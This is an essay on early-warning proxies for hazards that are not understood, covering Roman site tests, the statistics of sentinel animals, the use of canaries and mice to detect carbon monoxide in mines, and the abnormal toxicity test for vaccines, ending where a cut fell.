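# Canaries and other early detection proxies for hazards that are not understood

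## What an early detection proxy is and what it takes for granted

An early detection proxy is anything people watch or measure in place of a danger itself, to get a warning in time to act. *Animals as Sentinels* (US National Research Council, 1991) treats the canary in the coal mine as the classic case. The practice is much older than the use of canaries, and it tends to appear wherever people have reason to fear something they cannot see, measure or explain.

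Two early instances come from Vitruvius's *The Ten Books on Architecture*, a Roman building manual of the first century BC. Vitruvius urged readers to return to an old way of choosing a site for a town or an army post. The founders sacrificed cattle that had grazed there and examined their livers. If the first livers were dark or abnormal, they killed more animals to find out whether those particular animals were diseased or the local food was at fault. If the livers still looked bad, they reasoned that the water and food would be just as unhealthy for people, and they moved elsewhere. In Joseph Gwilt's translation, they accepted a site when most of the livers looked sound; in Morris Morgan's, they made many trials before they began to build.

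The other instance concerns wells. Vitruvius wrote that currents of air rise through cracks in the earth into the shaft and stop the breath of the men digging there, so that anyone who does not get out quickly dies. The precaution was to lower a lighted lamp first. A man could follow if the lamp stayed alight, but if it went out, the diggers had to cut air shafts on either side of the well to carry the vapour off.

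Both practices guard against a *hazard*, meaning something able to cause harm, whether or not anyone has identified it. In the well, the hazard is bad air. On the town site, it is whatever in the grass or water spoils the livers, and the founders had no name for it. A *mechanism* is the chain of causes by which a hazard produces its harm. Vitruvius thought that bodies consist of four elements and break down when they have too much or too little of one. His theory is wrong, but a founder with a better one would have killed the same cattle and, on finding the same livers, left the same site. Much of the appeal of early detection proxies is that they can work for people who are quite mistaken about the hazard they face.

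*Latency* is the time between exposure to a hazard and the first visible harm. *Lead time* is the time between the proxy's alarm and serious harm to those it protects. The Roman tests gave ample lead time because they were done before anyone went down the well or moved into the town. There is less lead time when people and the proxy are exposed together. In 1968, chickens in western Japan fell ill from feed containing rice oil contaminated with PCBs, industrial chemicals that had leaked from the coils of a heating system. People were eating oil from the same source. According to the National Research Council, the chickens showed signs of poisoning within weeks, while the human disease took months to develop, and the human epidemic came six months after investigators had found out what was making the chickens ill. The difference in latency gave half a year of lead time, which was not used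 to prevent the epidemic.

The remaining terms concern error. *Sensitivity* is the share of dangerous cases in which the proxy gives an alarm. For the founders, this is the share of unhealthy sites where the cattle have bad livers. *Specificity* is the share of harmless cases in which the proxy gives no alarm, or the share of healthy sites where the livers look fine. *Predictive value* is the share of alarms that are true. The founders sacrificed a second round of cattle to try to improve predictive value, by ruling out alarms caused by a sick cow rather than a bad site.

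### Four ways of not understanding a hazard

To call a danger "not understood" can mean at least four things, and they leave people in rather different positions.

People may know what the agent is but be unable to measure it on the spot. Miners with canaries were in this position, because chemists could identify carbon monoxide in a laboratory, but that was little help underground. Proxies are easiest to check in such cases, because someone can expose the animal to a known amount of the agent and observe the effect.

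Or they may know the source but not the agent. The National Research Council gives the example of smoking. When epidemiologists showed that smoking causes lung cancer, they had not implicated any single chemical, but the finding still mattered because it identified something people could avoid. Similarly, the Roman founders could leave the site but could not have cleaned it up, because they didn't know what to remove.

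People may also know the agent but not how it harms. The first users of X-rays could switch them on and off at will without knowing how the rays injured the body. In an older case, Vitruvius noticed that men who cast lead were pale, attributed this to fumes that burned the virtues out of their blood, and concluded that nobody should carry drinking water in lead pipes. The advice was good, but he was reasoning from workshop fumes to piped water, and without the true mechanism he could not tell whether the inference was sound. Lead is poisonous whether it is inhaled or swallowed, which is not true of many other substances.

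A hazard is hardest to deal with when only its harm is known. Dogs, cattle, pigs and turkeys that had eaten mouldy peanut meal and grain once developed a severe liver disease called hepatitis X, which investigators only later traced to aflatoxin, a poison that the mould produces. Until someone finds the cause of such a disease, nobody can say whether people are exposed to it too or which foods they should avoid.

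Historical cases differ in this respect, and a single case can change as the inquiry goes on. Doctors who screened donated blood before anyone had found the hepatitis C virus knew the source and the harm. The investigation at Minamata in Japan began with sick animals and people and no known agent. A proxy should not be expected to perform equally well in both situations, since only people who know something about the hazard independently of the proxy can find out how often the proxy misses it.

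### Sentinels, surrogate tests and bioassays

A *sentinel* is a living proxy: an animal or group of people that a hazard harms sooner or more visibly than those the proxy is meant to protect. The founders' cattle and the lead workers were both sentinels. Vitruvius also used people to judge a natural spring. Before laying any conduit, the builder was to look at those who lived nearby. If they had strong frames, fresh complexions, sound legs and clear eyes, the water was judged good. This inspection misses anyone the water has killed. Rabinowitz, Gordon and colleagues, in *Animals as Sentinels of Human Environmental Health Hazards* (2005), call this problem late-look bias, meaning that a survey at a single moment undercounts exposure to anything fatal.

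A newly dug spring has no neighbours who have been drinking from it, so Vitruvius had the builder sprinkle its water into a vessel of good bronze and see whether it left a spot. This is a *surrogate test*, which checks for something that tends to accompany a hazard when people cannot test for the hazard itself. A better-founded example comes from the American oyster trade. In the winter of 1924, health authorities traced widespread typhoid outbreaks to oysters from sewage-polluted water. The National Research Council explains that typhoid bacteria were hard to measure, so inspectors instead counted faecal coliforms, common gut bacteria that are plentiful in sewage. A high count in an oyster means that sewage has reached it and may have brought typhoid bacteria too.

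A *bioassay* is a test that exposes a living thing to a sample and records what happens to it. Some species of plankton make a toxin that builds up in clams and mussels and can kill a person who eats them. American states test samples from the growing areas, usually on mice and against a standard preparation of the toxin, and close an area to harvesting when the toxin content reaches 80 micrograms per 100 grams of edible meat. The mouse has never lived in the bay, and the experimenter decides what it receives, how much and when, and can keep other mice for comparison. This makes the result far easier to interpret than a dead gull on the beach. However, the mouse is exposed only to what is in the sample, and only for as long as the test lasts, whereas the founders' cattle were exposed to everything they ate and drank at the site for as long as they had grazed there.

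Proxies of all these kinds also differ in whether they respond to the cause of the harm or only correlate with it. The mouse in the shellfish test responds to the same thing that would injure people. Coliform counts track typhoid only because both come from sewage, and they would fail if a worker who carried typhoid infected clean oysters in the packing shed. The lamp in the well responds to the cause of harm when the air has too little oxygen, which flames and men both need. But it keeps burning in air containing enough carbon monoxide or hydrogen sulphide to kill, so the promise that a man may descend "without danger" after a lit lamp was too strong.

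Nobody can now know what the founders saw in the livers, but it may have been liver fluke, a parasite that cattle pick up on wet pasture. If so, the fluke was probably not the main threat to the future townspeople, because marshy ground also breeds the mosquitoes that carry malaria. The test would have worked by correlation, though the people using it believed they were looking at the cause. The difference would have mattered only if something broke the correlation. For example, if a farmer had found a way to rid his herd of flukes, the livers would have looked healthy while the malaria remained.

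Vitruvius's own supporting evidence shows the opposite error. He reports that cattle on one bank of a river in Crete had normal spleens, while those on the other bank, near Gortyna, had no perceptible spleen. Physicians investigated and found a herb that the cattle were chewing, which they then gathered as a medicine for people with diseased spleens. Vitruvius took the story as confirmation that food and water reveal whether a site is healthy. It shows that the animals were affected by something in their food, but not that the same thing was bad for people, and by his account it wasn't.

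*Daphnia as a Sentinel Species for Environmental Health Protection* (2022) gives three conditions for an animal to serve as a canary: it is more sensitive than people, shares their environment, and shows an effect that is easy to detect. The National Research Council distinguishes two forms of greater sensitivity, a faster response to the same exposure and a response at a lower dose. Sharing an environment does not guarantee the same exposure. An animal that wanders over many square kilometres reveals little about one waste dump, and a pet dog in a contaminated house takes in more dust and soil than its owner does.

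These requirements partly conflict. The animal has to be harmed by the same things as people, but sooner or more easily. If it is very similar to people, it gives little warning, and the more it differs from them, the less reason there is to think that what harms it will also harm them. Knowing how the hazard causes harm would settle how much difference is acceptable, but people who depend on a sentinel often lack that knowledge.

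Researchers use these terms more loosely than they are defined here. O'Brien, Kaneene and Poppenga (1993) complained that researchers used "indicator", "monitor" and "sentinel" in confusing and ambiguous ways, and proposed standard definitions. One source of confusion is that many so-called sentinels suffer no harm. *The coastal environment and human health* (2008) counts as sentinels both wildlife that shows early signs of illness and wildlife that merely concentrates a contaminant. Mussels and oysters can hold some chemicals at ten thousand or even a hundred thousand times the concentration in the surrounding water. Such animals sample the water very well, but somebody has to know which chemical to look for in their flesh, whereas a sick animal can alert people to a chemical that nobody has thought of.

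### How far to trust an alarm, or a silence

Suppose inspectors test one million samples, of which 1 in 10,000 is dangerous, with a proxy that has a respectable sensitivity of 90% and specificity of 99%. The proxy gives an alarm for 90 of the 100 dangerous samples and misses the other 10. It also gives a false alarm for 1% of the 999,900 harmless samples, or 9,999 of them. Of the 10,089 alarms, 90 are true, so the predictive value is about 0.9%, or one true alarm in 112.

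The general formula, with *p* for the share of samples that are dangerous, is

predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)).

The predictive value depends heavily on *p*. If 1 sample in 10 were dangerous, the same proxy would give 90,000 true alarms and 9,000 false ones, for a predictive value of about 91%. A proxy that works well where danger is common can therefore become a nuisance when people use it unchanged where danger is rare.

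The Roman habit of killing more cattle after a bad result makes sense in this light. If the inspectors retest each of the 10,089 flagged samples, and the errors of the second test are independent of those of the first, about 81 dangerous samples and 100 harmless ones give a second alarm. The predictive value rises from under 1% to about 45%, but the inspectors now miss 19 dangerous samples instead of 10. Independence is also a large assumption. A parasite that had spread through the whole herd would have darkened the second batch of livers for the same reason as the first, so further sacrifices would have added little information.

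All of this arithmetic requires knowing which samples were dangerous. Sensitivity is the fraction of truly dangerous cases that the proxy detects, so calculating it means counting the cases the proxy missed. When nobody has identified the hazard, those missed cases become known only through the people they harm.

When a proxy has given no warning, a different problem is how much safety a run of good results establishes. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) addresses this problem for surgeons who read about operations with a complication rate of zero. It uses the rule of three, which it credits to Hanley. If no harm has occurred in *n* trials, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the risk is about 3/*n*, provided *n* is greater than 30.

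If each trial carries a risk *r*, the chance of getting through *n* independent trials without harm is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives *n* × ln(1 − *r*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small risks, ln(1 − *r*) is close to −*r*, so *r* is close to 3/*n*. No harm in 300 trials is therefore still compatible with a risk of 1%. If the risk were higher, such a record would occur less than 5% of the time.

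The limit falls slowly as trials accumulate, and lowering it to 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 trials without a single harm. Ten healthy livers are too few for the shortcut, but the full calculation still works, and it shows that about a quarter of the cattle on the site could have been diseased. The limit covers only harm that is visible when someone checks, so any number of short trials can miss a hazard with a long latency.

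### What researchers have checked

The National Research Council studied the subject because a federal agency responsible for hazardous waste sites and chemical releases had asked how useful studies of animals could be in assessing risks to people. Its committee defined an animal sentinel system as one in which people regularly and systematically collect and analyse data on animals exposed to environmental contaminants to identify possible health hazards to other animals or humans. By that definition, the Roman founders used sentinels but did not have a sentinel system, because they stopped looking once they had chosen a site.

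The committee said such a system should detect harmful chemicals or mixtures before studies of human illness or laboratory animals would, so that people can reduce their exposure while the search for the specific agent continues. For example, acute lead poisoning in a pet dog is a warning of chronic lead poisoning in the household's children. Mesothelioma in a dog, a cancer associated with asbestos, suggests asbestos in the home years before the owners would be expected to fall ill.

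The National Research Council committee judged the miners' canaries effective, but acknowledged that nobody had tried to measure how much gas the birds breathed. It also concluded that researchers had usually not done enough to evaluate the predictive value of animal sentinels in general for human health.

Fourteen years later Rabinowitz and colleagues measured the gap by searching MEDLINE, the main index of medical literature, for studies from 1966 to 2002 of animals that could serve as sentinels for human health. They found 1,236 studies, 338 on chemical hazards and 898 on infectious diseases. They drew 50 at random from each group, and a veterinarian and a physician reviewed all 100 to identify what connected the animals to people.

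| Share of studies that included | Chemical hazards | Infectious diseases |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that people shared the exposure | 8% | 68% |
| Evidence on differences in susceptibility between species | 4% | 18% |
| Data on human health outcomes | 0% | 62% |

The zero should be read with care because the team excluded studies indexed under humans to keep the chemical search manageable, and they say this may explain part of the difference. The exclusion cannot easily explain the rest of the table. Even among the infection studies, where the links to people were much better, fewer than one in five offered anything on whether the animals were more or less susceptible than humans. Without that information, nobody can say whether a healthy animal is reassuring. The designs were also often weak. Many studies compared animals at a polluted site with animals at a cleaner one at a single point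 in time, which cannot show that the exposure came before the illness. Only a handful followed animals forward in time.

Presenting animal and human cases side by side does not show that one predicts the other. *Linkages between animal and human health sentinel data* (Scotch, Odofin and Rabinowitz, 2009) examined 465 studies that related animal disease to human disease and found that only 6% used the animal data to estimate human risk quantitatively. Researchers who attempted this did not always agree. For West Nile virus, which kills crows, one group reported that clusters of dead crows predicted the risk to people, while another reported that sightings of dead crows were a less reliable guide than testing mosquitoes.

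In *Silent Infection, Early Warning*, Vinnie-Siow, Tan and colleagues (2026) reviewed 390 reports on Crimean–Congo haemorrhagic fever, a tick-borne disease that can kill people but generally causes no symptoms in the animals that carry it. They found antibodies, a trace of past infection, in 73% of the 5,377 camels for which they had counts. This is good evidence that the virus has been present in the area. The reviewers judged that prospective studies still have to determine whether such a signal predicts later human cases.

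## Canaries and mice in coal mines

Coal miners named gases by their effects long before anyone had analysed them. They called any bad air a "damp". Black damp put out lamps, fire damp exploded, and stink damp smelled of rotten eggs. White damp came from coal that had heated or caught fire, and killed with very little warning. Afterdamp was whatever filled the tunnels after an explosion.

The names were good enough to work by, but they gave little information about what the gases were. People thought black damp was carbon dioxide, for instance, until the 1890s. *Carbonic Oxide Poisoning in Mines with Special Reference to the Tylorstown Explosion*, a thesis by the medical officer of a Welsh colliery, credits the correction to an inspector of mines named Atkinson and to J. S. Haldane, a physiologist at Oxford. They showed that black damp is what remains of air after coal has taken up its oxygen,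 about 87% nitrogen and 13% carbon dioxide. Fire damp is methane. White damp is carbon monoxide, then called carbonic oxide, which is also the most dangerous part of afterdamp.

### What a flame could and could not show

The miners' older proxy was the flame of their lamps, the same test Vitruvius described for wells. An ordinary lamp goes out when oxygen falls from its normal 21% of the air to about 17%, whereas a man at rest usually notices nothing until it reaches about 12%. Haldane reported in *Causes of Death in Colliery Explosions and Underground Fires* (1896) that about 15% of black damp in the air puts out a lamp, but it takes about 60% to produce alarming symptoms in a man. The carbon dioxide in black damp also gives warning, because it makes people pant well before the shortage of oxygen becomes serious.

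The same flame gave a rough measurement of methane. *Gases Found in Coal Mines* (Burrell and Seibert, 1914), a US Bureau of Mines circular for miners, explains that a small pale cap appears over a lowered flame at about 1.5 or 2% methane and grows taller as the gas increases. Methane does not explode until it reaches about 5.5%, so a careful miner had time to leave.

Acetylene lamps keep burning until oxygen falls to 12 or 13%, and some people objected to them because a lamp that stays lit at such low levels gives less warning. The Colliery Guardian (1913), a British trade paper, printed the Bureau's suggestion that miners watch for the flame to dim instead of waiting for it to go out. At about 16% oxygen, an acetylene flame looks like an ordinary wick flame in pure air.

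Such a lamp does not warn of carbon monoxide in time, because the gas kills in amounts too small to displace much oxygen. Haldane calculated that afterdamp puts out a lamp when it makes up about 16% of the air. By then the air contains about 0.5% carbon monoxide, and 0.2% is enough to kill. Because carbon monoxide burns, it would form a cap on the flame above about 1%, but afterdamp contains so much nitrogen that the lamp goes out first. Burrell and Seibert told miners that they would have trouble seeing the effect of even 1.5% carbon monoxide on a flame, and that this amount would overpower them almost at once. Some miners had wrongly believed that a lengthening or brightening flame revealed the gas while it was still harmless.

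The lamp's good record with other gases made this worse. Men had learned from experience that they could breathe wherever a lamp burned well, and Haldane had no doubt that some had died because they relied on the lamp.

### The dead at Tylorstown

At about half past five on the morning of 27 January 1896, coal dust carried an explosion through the Tylorstown colliery in South Wales. Most of the night shift had finished and the day shift had not yet gone down, so only 90 men were underground. Fifty-seven of them died. Haldane arrived the next day. Morris, the colliery's doctor, had already examined 12 of the bodies, and he and Haldane examined the other 45 together, along with about 30 horses.

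Haldane attributed 52 of the deaths to afterdamp and only five to the violence of the explosion. His main evidence was the colour of the bodies. Blood loaded with carbon monoxide turns carmine, and many of the dead had pink lips and nails and looked alive. He took blood from two of them. One had slight burns and a thick coat of dust, and the other lay unmarked beside a lighted lamp. In both, carbon monoxide occupied 79% of the haemoglobin, the red pigment that carries oxygen.

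Haldane considered whether the bodies could have absorbed the gas after death. One man had injured his face in the explosion and had a small blister of blood inside his lip. The blood in the blister, which had left the circulation when he was injured, was dark blue, while the lip around it was carmine. If the gas had seeped in through the skin, it would have reddened both. The men who died of their injuries also had blue blood where he could examine it, although their burns showed that they had lain where the gas was dense.

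The rescuers' experience supported the same conclusion. A manager named Thomas led a party in, felt ill and withdrew, then tried again and collapsed, along with one of his men. His lamp burned perfectly throughout, and as he was losing consciousness he thought he was walking into pure air. He survived because the party had left men behind in good air who could drag the others out. The flame had given no warning of the poison, but it allowed Haldane to rule out suffocation, because lamps burning like this needed at least 18% oxygen.

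Two more explosions that spring gave similar results. At Brancepeth, carbon monoxide caused 19 of the 20 deaths, and at Micklefield, Haldane attributed all 46 deaths he examined to it.

These findings changed what rescuers could hope to achieve. Haldane estimated that men lying in the path of an explosion took between 40 minutes and an hour to die. He also found from the records of thirteen explosions since 1880 that over 70% of the victims lay in or beside the main haulage roads, which the explosions had filled with gas. Many had survived the blast and then walked into the afterdamp on their way to the shaft. Rescuers therefore had good reason to hurry in, but they could not tell where the air was deadly.

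### A known gas that nobody could measure underground

The people who first carried small animals into mines to detect carbon monoxide knew what they were looking for and how it killed, although the canary has since become a figure of speech for a warning of unknown danger. In *Two Memoirs on the Variation of Color in the Venous Blood*, Claude Bernard described experiments from about half a century before Tylorstown, which showed that carbon monoxide displaces the oxygen in the blood corpuscles. The corpuscles keep circulating but can no longer support life. Bernard believed that oxygen could not displace the gas again, but Haldane's experiments, several of them on himself, showed that it can, given some hours in fresh air.

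Haldane also had a colour test that could detect the gas down to 0.01%, but it depended on comparing shades of pink and yellow in daylight, so samples had to be taken to the surface. This was slow and could be dangerous. After a fire at a lead mine on the Isle of Man in 1897, the inspector who collected a sample nearly died, and others had to carry him out unconscious.

A few years later, Nasmyth reviewed the alternatives in *Carbonic Oxide in Mines*, a medical thesis from the Fife coalfield in Scotland. Paper soaked in palladium chloride turns black in carbon monoxide, but slowly, and other substances found in mines also blacken it. A lamp with a hydrogen flame could detect the gas only at 0.25% or above, which is already deadly.

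Haldane proposed carrying a mouse, either in a cage or in the chimney of a safety lamp closed with wire gauze. Any small warm-blooded animal would do. He advised rescuers to treat the danger as imminent once the mouse lost consciousness, and suggested keeping a few white mice in the stables or the engine house of the ventilating fan. More could be kept in cages near the coal face, where trapped men could use them to judge whether to stay where they were. An accidental trial of the idea had already taken place at Tylorstown, where rescuers saw wild mice running about in a part of the mine where no man survived. Haldane took this to mean that the afterdamp there had been harmlessly thin in places.

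Rescuers quickly took up the proposal. *Progress in State Medicine*, a medical review of the time, reports that the mouse test was very useful in exploring the Snaefell mine after a disaster that killed nineteen men. Rats took twice as long as mice to react.

In 1901 gas from an underground fire killed two men at the Hill of Beath colliery in Fife. Seven others went down to look for them without any precautions, and five of the seven died. The next party followed the general manager, Rowan, who carried a caged canary and used its fall from the perch as the signal to retreat. Nasmyth, who treated the casualties, came to prefer canaries to mice because the gas weakens the limbs early, and anyone can see that a bird has fallen off its perch, whereas the first signs in a mouse require closer observation.

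Nasmyth also saw that a fallen canary proves the air contains something dangerous but does not show which gas it is or how much there is. This hardly mattered to a rescue party, because the right response was to retreat in any case and because dangerous air is common enough after a fire that most alarms are true. It mattered more to a manager trying to clear the mine. Nasmyth examined the blood of rats and mice that had died underground to see whether carbon monoxide was still present.

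### Why the small animal collapses first

Haldane put the attraction of haemoglobin for carbon monoxide at about 250 times its attraction for oxygen. Air is about 21% oxygen, so roughly 0.1% of carbon monoxide is enough to compete with it on equal terms, and blood left in such air ends up carrying about as much of one as of the other. His figures for higher concentrations follow the same proportion. If *c* is the percentage of carbon monoxide in otherwise normal air, then

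share of haemoglobin finally taken up by the gas = *c* / (*c* + 0.1).

The formula predicts that the gas will bind half of the haemoglobin at a concentration of 0.1%, two thirds at 0.2% and three quarters at 0.3%. A man feels dizzy and weak when the gas has bound a little over a quarter of his haemoglobin, and he loses the use of his legs at about half. The formula gives the maximum share, reached when the blood takes up gas no faster than it gives it off, and does not include the size of the animal.

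Body size affects how fast carbon monoxide in the blood approaches its limit. Haldane estimated the time for a man. An adult's blood can hold about 2 pints (1.1 litres) of carbon monoxide. At rest, he breathes 10 to 12 pints of air a minute and absorbs about 60% of the carbon monoxide in it. If the air contains 0.1% carbon monoxide, he absorbs about 0.007 pints a minute, so he takes about two and a quarter hours to absorb one pint, half his capacity. A man who is moving breathes much more, and Haldane estimated that he would take only an hour. Doubling the concentration halves these times. These estimates are rough, partly because uptake slows as the blood nears its limit.

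Small animals lose heat quickly and need a lot of oxygen for their size, so they breathe far more air in proportion to their blood. Haldane estimated that a mouse's blood becomes saturated with carbon monoxide about twenty times as fast as that of a man at rest. He tested this by breathing air containing 0.4% carbon monoxide alongside a mouse. The mouse was visibly ill after about a minute and a half and unconscious within five minutes, while Haldane did not feel much affected for half an hour.

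The lead time comes from the difference between these two rates. The animal and the man breathe the same air, which affects them in much the same way, but it affects the animal first. Smithsonian magazine's *What Happened to the Canary in the Coal Mine?* gives a slightly different account, in which the birds showed symptoms long before gas levels became critical for the miners. That suggests the gas built up slowly around everybody. Rescuers more often walked into air that was already deadly, and the bird collapsed while they still had time to get out.

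The magazine also attributes the canary's quick reaction to its air sacs, which let a bird take in oxygen when it breathes out as well as in. The air sacs may well contribute, but pigeons have them too and were poor detectors.

### The Bureau of Mines experiments

The US Bureau of Mines compared species directly, and the Colliery Guardian printed its results in February 1913. The results below are for air containing 0.25% carbon monoxide.

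| | Time in the gas | First distress | Collapse | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 3 minutes | 2 minutes | 3 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Mouse | 12 minutes | 6 minutes | 12 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Man | 20 minutes | 1 hour after leaving | none | 8 hours |

The man was either Burrell or Seibert, since their circular says one of them did the experiment. He walked out after 20 minutes with little discomfort and became very sick an hour later. By Haldane's arithmetic, the gas would have taken up only about a sixth of his haemoglobin if he had been sitting still, well below the level at which men became weak. How he felt was no guide to how much gas he had taken in. Nasmyth had noticed something similar at Hill of Beath, where men who could walk to the cage underground needed help getting out of it at the surface.

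The Colliery Guardian also reported on other birds. Pigeons showed only slight distress after 11 minutes at 0.25%, long after a canary would have collapsed. English sparrows did not survive captivity. The Bureau thought a canary and a mouse would make a good combination.

At a lower concentration, 0.16%, the canary and the mouse differed much more in their reactions. A canary showed distress after 3 minutes and fell from its perch after 18, while a mouse was only slightly weak after an hour.

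At Haldane's rates, a man walking about in 0.16% would lose the use of his legs after about 37 minutes. If a rescue party had walked through such air for 18 minutes when the canary fell, they would need another 18 minutes to walk back, and would reach fresh air with about a minute to spare. This assumes the gas is equally concentrated all the way, which is close to the worst case. Even so, it shows that the canary's fall, the unmistakable signal Nasmyth liked, comes late. The first distress comes 15 minutes earlier, but somebody has to be watching the bird closely to notice it.

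If the same party had carried only a mouse, they would have been helpless before it gave any clear sign. By Haldane's formula, the gas should eventually take up about 60% of haemoglobin in such air, and a mouse should reach that level within minutes. Since the Bureau's mouse was only slightly weak, either mice can tolerate more of the gas in their blood than men can, or their blood takes up less of it. *The Miner and the Mouse*, a 1905 newspaper article, however, describes an inspector's tests at the Cambrian colliery in Wales, where 0.1% of the gas was enough to make tame mice sluggish and unsteady. The animals may have differed, or the inspector may have counted signs that the Bureau did not.

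In a later Bureau study, *The Response of Japanese Waltzing Mice and Canaries to Carbon Monoxide*, Yant, Patty and colleagues (1930) warned that the margin of time "is not very wide", because the man is absorbing gas the whole time the animal takes to show symptoms. They added that an occasional canary tolerates more gas than average, so a party relying on one could suffer very uncomfortable and possibly serious poisoning before the bird showed symptoms. Carrying a second bird would reduce this risk, but nobody could identify tolerant birds by sight.

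They also worried about animals that sat still. Exertion speeds up breathing and circulation, so an active animal absorbs gas faster. Rescuers therefore tried to keep the animals active while walking slowly and staying calm themselves. Fright and the effort of staying on a swaying perch usually kept a canary active enough, though the birds tended to go quiet in cold air. Ordinary mice were a bigger problem because they grew inactive with use and huddled in a corner of the cage. This slowed the poisoning and also hid it, since a poisoned mouse huddles too. This is presumably why the Bureau was interested in waltzing mice, a strain with an inherited defect that makes them run in circles.

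### Slow poisoning

The canary's advantage is that it responds quickly, which helps little when the gas concentration is low and the exposure long. By Haldane's formula, carbon monoxide at 0.05% in air can bind at most one third of the haemoglobin. A canary reaches that limit in minutes and a man in hours. If one third is too little to make the bird fall off its perch, it will still be sitting there at the end of the shift. The National Research Council distinguishes between a faster response and a response at a lower dose. The canary certainly responds faster, but whether it responds at a lower dose depends on how much carbon monoxide in the blood it can tolerate compared with a man, which cannot be determined from its breathing rate.

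People at the time knew that even low concentrations of the gas were harmful. Haldane found that a few hours in 0.07% made him dizzy at the slightest effort and left him with a headache for twelve hours. *The Miner and the Mouse* quotes him as warning that breathing 0.05% for several hours may cause fainting or dizziness on exertion, and that probably anything over 0.02% will in time noticeably reduce a man's power to work. The lowest concentration for which the Colliery Guardian gives a canary result is 0.16%, eight times that last figure. At 0.16% the bird took six times as long to fall as it did at 0.25%, although the concentration was only about a third lower. One would expect this of an animal approaching the limit of what it can detect, but results at two concentrations cannot show where that limit lies.

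Canaries also recovered from the gas much faster than men did. The Bureau found that a canary could collapse several times in a day and still react as promptly as before. Haldane estimated that a badly poisoned man needs about six hours in fresh air to clear the gas from his blood, and warned that anyone who goes back before then will succumb sooner. If a party withdrew when its canary collapsed and went back in once the bird recovered, the men would still have gas in their blood, so they would get less warning than on the first attempt. Haldane advised keeping other men in reserve in clean air.

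The Bureau cautioned against drawing any parallel between the birds' recovery and the effects of the gas on men. According to the Colliery Guardian, some men had taken months to recover from severe slow poisoning and had suffered serious after-effects. A canary's revival in seven minutes gave no indication of these lasting effects. Haldane had wanted a small animal to show whether a rescuer would still be able to stand in a quarter of an hour, and the canary was a good guide to that.

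### The end of the birds

British mines used canaries for most of the twentieth century. Some cages had an oxygen cylinder on top, so that a miner could shut the door and revive the bird after it fell. By 1981 the British government was planning to replace canaries with "electronic noses", hand-held detectors with a digital reading, and in December 1986, according to Smithsonian magazine, it outlawed the birds' use. The new detectors showed the amount of gas in the air, the figure Nasmyth had missed, so miners could act on concentrations too low to make a canary fall. Miners had mixed feelings about the change because they had whistled to the birds as they worked and treated them as pets.

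## Animals injected with medicines to find unknown contaminants

Mine rescuers carried canaries to detect a gas that chemists had already identified. For most of the twentieth century, makers of vaccines and serums used animals to check for contaminants of any kind. Before selling a batch, they injected some of it into a few mice and guinea pigs and waited to see whether the animals stayed well. This procedure, called the abnormal toxicity test, general safety test or innocuity test, is about as close as anyone has come to a test for any hazard.

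### From two poisons to any poison

The test was first used to detect two known poisons, phenol and tetanus toxin. Around 1900, doctors treated diphtheria with antiserum, a blood product from horses immune to the diphtheria toxin. Manufacturers preserved it with phenol, which is itself poisonous, and had no adequate chemical method of measuring how much a bottle contained. EFPIA's *Rationale for Removing Abnormal Toxicity Testing* (2015), a position paper from the European federation of drug manufacturers, explains that manufacturers used mice because mice are susceptible to phenol. At about the same time, they began using guinea pigs to detect tetanus toxin, which could get into the serum if the horse had tetanus. In 1901, thirteen children in St Louis died of tetanus after receiving diphtheria antiserum from an infected horse, and injecting a guinea pig with the serum first would probably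 have saved them.

In both uses, people knew which poison they feared and had an animal sensitive to it. *Removal of the innocuity test from The International Pharmacopoeia and WHO recommendations* (Lei, Schmidt and colleagues, 2020) describes how the procedure later became a general check for toxic contaminants, except those that had their own tests, such as bacterial endotoxins. The Soviet Union adopted it for antibiotics in 1961. EFPIA cites German manuals from 1906 and 1915, so the 1950s date that some accounts give for the test fits its spread better than its origin.

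The method changed little as its purpose expanded to finding unknown contaminants. Mice had been a good choice for detecting phenol and guinea pigs for detecting tetanus toxin, but that was no reason to expect either species to react to whatever else might get into a vaccine.

### Seven animals and seven days

A pharmacopoeia is an official book of standards for medicines. The British Pharmacopoeia's *Appendix XIV E. Test for Abnormal Toxicity* gives the European version of the test. For a vaccine or an antiserum, the steps are:

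1. Take five healthy mice weighing 17 to 24 grams and two healthy guinea pigs weighing 250 to 400 grams.
2. Inject one human dose into the abdomen of each animal, up to a limit of 1 millilitre for a mouse and 5 millilitres for a guinea pig.
3. Watch the animals for seven days.
4. Pass the batch if they all stay well. Reject it if more than one animal of either species dies.
5. If one animal dies or falls ill, repeat the test on a new group, and pass the batch only if every animal in that group stays well.

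Other medicines have a quicker form of the test. The tester injects the medicine into a vein of each of five mice over 15 to 30 seconds, waits 24 hours, and counts only deaths.

Five mice are very few. Suppose a batch is toxic enough that each mouse has a probability *q* of dying. The batch passes the quick form if all five mice survive, or if exactly one dies and all five in the second group survive:

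probability of passing = (1 − *q*)⁵ + 5*q*(1 − *q*)⁴ × (1 − *q*)⁵.

A batch that kills half the mice on average has about a 4% chance of passing. The chance rises to 46% for a batch that kills a fifth of them and 78% for one that kills a tenth.

The large dose makes up for some of this. EFPIA calculates that a human dose is 3,000 times as much per kilogram for a 20-gram mouse as for a 60-kilogram person, and 150 times as much for a large guinea pig. If a contaminant acts quickly and poisons mice and people at similar doses per kilogram, the mice will die from a quantity far too small to hurt a patient, so the test could be quite sensitive to it.

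Injecting a medicine into animals and watching them for a week doesn't detect contaminants that take longer to cause harm or that harm only people. In 1942 a yellow fever vaccine containing human serum infected American soldiers with hepatitis B, and about 50,000 of them went to hospital, mostly two months or more after the injection. Mice and guinea pigs don't catch hepatitis B, so injecting more of them or watching them for longer would not have revealed the contamination.

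### Thousands of batches without a true alarm

In 1994 the Paul Ehrlich Institute, which regulates vaccines in Germany, sent a questionnaire to every manufacturer with a vaccine licensed there. The companies that replied made most of the vaccine produced in Europe and North America, according to *Elimination of abnormal toxicity test for sera and certain vaccines* (Schwanig, Nagel and colleagues, 1997).

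*Analysis of historical data to accelerate deletion of Abnormal Toxicity Test requirement* (Kumar, Deeba and colleagues, 2024) summarises the German results. One survey covered about 4,367 tests, which used almost 19,000 mice and 8,700 guinea pigs. Another analysis covered 5,896 tests. No batch failed in either. The two probably overlap, so their totals should not be added. EFPIA reports no true positives among several thousand results for vaccines.

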